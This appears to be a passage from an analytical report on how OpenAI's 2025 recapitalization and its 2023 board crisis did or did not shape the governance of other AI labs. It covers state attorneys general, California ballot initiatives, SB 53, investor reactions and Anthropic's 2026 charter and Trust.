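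| Murati's board vote | Spring 2025 | The plan to end nonprofit control | Cannot be decided |
| SpaceX acquires xAI | February 2026 | The final terms | Coincidence |
| Anthropic's founders take 50.1% of the general vote | November 2026 | The final terms | Coincidence, on present evidence |

The influence could also have run in the other direction. Anthropic's Trust received its Class T stock in May 2023, more than two years before the OpenAI Foundation received its Class N stock. Both classes let people who are supposed to serve a mission choose directors, regardless of how much of the company they own. If either company copied the other, OpenAI copied Anthropic. But OpenAI may not have copied any AI lab, since foundations were controlling businesses through special voting stock long before AI companies existed.

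### How far the attorneys general can reach

Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. The charity was a Delaware nonprofit, but California had a say because its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in the state. The California Department of Justice (2025) based its side of the agreement on that act.

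The memorandum describes the Act as protecting assets held by "public benefit corporations", which in California law are a type of nonprofit. Anthropic is a for-profit company under Delaware's PBC statute, and the shared name doesn't put its assets under the same supervision.

Neither attorney general could therefore use this authority to demand a safety committee from Anthropic, xAI or Thinking Machines, none of which is known to have had a nonprofit parent. Clause 23 also limits the memorandum's terms to the two parties and preserves their rights in every other transaction or lawsuit. An attorney general might use the terms as a starting point for negotiation if another AI charity tried to convert, but no court has ruled that the law requires them.

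States do have powers over labs without a charity. Under section 284 of the General Corporation Law, Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter if the corporation abuses its powers. This remedy is too drastic to be much use for changing how a healthy company tests its models. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI doesn't depend on the nonprofit. If the state wins, the result would affect other developers more directly than the 2025 agreement does, but because of OpenAI's conduct rather than its corporate form.

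Musk thought his lawsuit against OpenAI had set a bad precedent, but he overstated its effect. AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep quiet for a few years. The jury applied existing time limits to one plaintiff, and a federal trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The case also concerned a charity, so the decision gave for-profit labs no new freedom.

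The verdict did not bind the states either. Peter Molk, a law professor at the University of Florida, told Metz and Rocha that the case could still give the attorneys general a reason to revisit OpenAI's structure (*OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*). The other labs would have little to fear from that review, since it would concern OpenAI.

### Laws and proposals that followed

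The most direct attempt to respond to the OpenAI dispute with a law was a California ballot initiative. As Ballotpedia (2025) described it in December 2025, the initiative would let a new state board reverse a research charity's conversion to for-profit status if the conversion happened on or after 1 January 2024. It would also place a "charitable encumbrance" on assets, requiring their use for the original charitable purpose even after a transfer. The campaign asked Musk, Zuckerberg and other wealthy people for money in an open letter.

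The initiative covered organizations with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of research for the benefit of humanity, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. Anthropic might well meet both conditions, but it would not be covered because it has never been a nonprofit. xAI, which gave up its benefit status after the January 2024 cutoff, would be excluded for the same reason. The California Legislative Analyst's Office noted that an amended version would also cover companies that receive significant assets from research charities. A conventional lab could therefore come under the board's supervision by acquiring a charity's technology.

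The amended initiative would create a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board to define the continuing obligations of converted organizations. According to the official summary, the California Department of Justice's *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026), nonprofits controlling a converted company would also have to appoint independent directors. This requirement would address the main weakness critics see in OpenAI's settlement, which is that nearly the same people sit on the nonprofit's and the company's boards.

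A second proposal covered more than former charities. The summary in the California Department of Justice's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026) describes a commission to oversee AI developers incorporated in California as nonprofits or as "public benefit corporations". These developers would have to demonstrate their public benefit, reduce the risks of their systems and help workers displaced by AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so as the summary is worded, the measure would not apply to either.

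It would also give founders a reason to avoid mission-bound governance, because a lab that promised a public benefit could face a commission while a conventional competitor with the same models would not. Neither initiative is known to have become law, and no founder is known to have changed a charter because of either.

Some officials held up OpenAI's terms as a model. On the day the recapitalization closed, Senator Chris Coons praised Delaware for "setting an example of how to support companies" as they grow, in a statement from his office, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Coons represents Delaware, which earns substantial revenue from incorporating companies, and the example he praised was at least as much about growth as about restraint. He did not propose that other labs adopt a foundation or a mission-only rule for safety.

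Not For Private Gain treats the terms as a warning and a minimum standard. It still considers the recapitalization a loss but wants the attorneys general to enforce what survived. It calls the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face the most significant test of the arrangement so far. The public evidence of oversight is weak, which makes the settlement a doubtful model for anyone else.

Unlike the OpenAI settlement, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to large developers whatever their charter. The governor signed it in September 2025, a month before the recapitalization closed, so OpenAI's final terms could not have prompted it. Not For Private Gain report that OpenAI published a separate safety framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, and that the company risks penalties if it violates this framework.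 They consider it much weaker than OpenAI's older one, partly because it mostly covers models released to outsiders and not those used internally.

### What investors took from OpenAI

The best-documented influence on capital is that of rivals on OpenAI. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it had changed its structure to pursue its mission amid "intense competition from for-profit companies". According to Fortune, Altman told reporters that month that raising money might be easier if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", but that its mission ruled that out. The public benefit corporation was a compromise, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025) described it as meant to appeal more to investors.

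OpenAI had an interest in this account, because pointing to competitors made its contested plan look normal to the official who could oppose it. Still, the order of events supports it. In 2020, Delaware made the PBC form easier to adopt and to leave, and Anthropic had been a PBC since 2021. OpenAI adopted the form later, so its recapitalization can't explain why the earlier labs chose it.

There is one documented case of investors raising OpenAI's example with another lab. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the Thanksgiving weekend just after Altman's reinstatement answering anxious investors and clients who asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. The report doesn't show that they demanded new terms, and the Trust kept gaining board seats on its existing schedule.

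One later change that might be a response to events at OpenAI is the clause Anthropic added between 2023 and March 2025, under which some undisclosed decisions could require approval from either the investors' director or 61% of the board. If those decisions included dismissing the chief executive, the clause would have stopped a bare majority of Anthropic's board from doing what OpenAI's board did to Altman. But investors often ask for vetoes when they put in large sums, and Anthropic raised about $7 billion in the year to May 2024, which could explain the clause equally well. Choosing between these explanations would require the list of decisions or an account from someone who negotiated the clause.

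In a preview of Anthropic's listing, PitchBook (2026) gave the company's governance a score of 8.0 and credited it for being a single company and not a "multi-entity restructure" like OpenAI. The analysts thought the score could end up between 5.5 and 8.5, partly because they did not know whether the founders would take control or the Trust would keep its position. They were rewarding simplicity, so founders can learn little from the score about whether investors would accept a strict mission clause.

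In June Axios called Anthropic's PBC status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, and expected investors to have both companies' filings when Anthropic set its price. OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork soon after Anthropic, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors therefore did not have OpenAI's filing, and Anthropic had to explain a mission-bound structure to public investors first. When OpenAI lists, its bankers will be able to point to Anthropic's $81 billion offering, so Anthropic will again influence OpenAI.

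### Whether Anthropic's 2026 charter copied OpenAI

Anthropic's new charter is the best test of whether OpenAI's final terms influenced other companies, because Anthropic's lawyers could have read all of those terms. The charter differs from OpenAI's arrangement on the most important points. On safety questions, Anthropic's directors still balance profit against the public benefit, while OpenAI's must consider only the mission. People outside Anthropic's Trust can end the Trust, but only the OpenAI Foundation's own board can decide to give up its Class N stock.

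NPR reports that dissolving the Trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the stockholders with voting rights. If so, a single founder could block dissolution, which protects the Trust more than a majority vote inside Founder LLC would. But if all seven agreed, they could supply a majority of the stockholder vote themselves, unless the rule excludes their votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees, which may mean that the founders cannot dissolve the Trust alone.

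The founders' wish to keep control after heavy dilution explains the 50.1% vote better than OpenAI's outcome does, and investors had already bought shares with little say in Palantir and SpaceX. The stock exchange's rules don't explain the vote, because the Trust's board majority was enough to make Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic claimed in its prospectus that the structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News. It does at least differ from OpenAI's structure in combining a founder bloc with an independent trust.

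The closest resemblance is between the OpenAI Foundation's stake and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. But OpenAI's nonprofit received its shares in exchange for rights it already held, while Anthropic owed nothing to any charity. Anthropic's founders had also promised to give away most of their shares, so the fund may simply reflect their views on giving. No public statement connects the fund to OpenAI, and we cannot determine whether OpenAI's outcome led Anthropic to create it.

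### The board crisis as a warning

Israel told the worried callers that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Dario Amodei told Time that watching the crisis made him feel Anthropic's approach was right, because its checks and balances made such an event "much harder". These statements are the clearest example of a company defining itself against OpenAI.

The crisis over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 confirmed Anthropic's board design but did not cause it. Four months earlier, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* had described Anthropic's plan to hand control of its board to outside experts, and the founders had written the first version of the plan into their funding documents in 2021. OpenAI's influence came from what the founders had seen as employees there. Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter of principles. He and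 his co-founders left before its governance failed in public, but they had worked under a nonprofit board, and they chose a board for Anthropic that answered partly to stockholders.

Israel's assurance was also too strong. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*, an Anthropic spokesperson correctly said that the Trust could not remove the chief executive. But the Trust would in time elect most of the directors, and a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see a repeat happening at Anthropic. She thought Anthropic's main concern had been stability.

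Anthropic had a commercial reason to stress how it differed from OpenAI. During the crisis, some companies that had built their products entirely on OpenAI's GPT-4 looked for a second supplier, according to TheWrap. The difference may also have helped Anthropic recruit. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Such advantages give a lab good reason to advertise its governance, even if the events at OpenAI had no influence on its design.

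OpenAI's board crisis may have affected how the Trust used its powers. The Trust was due to elect its first director just before the crisis but did so about eight months late, and then left at least one of its seats empty until 2026. The trustees might have become cautious after watching a mission-bound board provoke its staff and investors. The delays might also have happened because the Trust had lost two of its five trustees, or because suitable directors are hard to find. Neither the trustees nor the company has said what caused them.

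Murati's reported voting power on the Thinking Machines board looks even more like a reaction to the crisis, because it would prevent the board from dismissing her as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. She was at OpenAI at the time and briefly ran the company in his place. But she may also have won those terms because investors were competing to fund her, and in her public remarks on OpenAI's failure she has argued for checks and balances, not founder control. The connection is even weaker for xAI, which dropped its benefit status six months after the crisis. Musk controlled the company with or without a benefit clause, so he had little reason to fear that its directors would turn against him, and he has never explained the change.

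Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, drew a different lesson from his dismissal. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that companies' own rules would prove unenforceable under the pressure of profit and that governments had to regulate AI. They were defending a decision that led to their losing their board seats, but they had also tested this kind of governance structure more severely than anyone who has designed one since.
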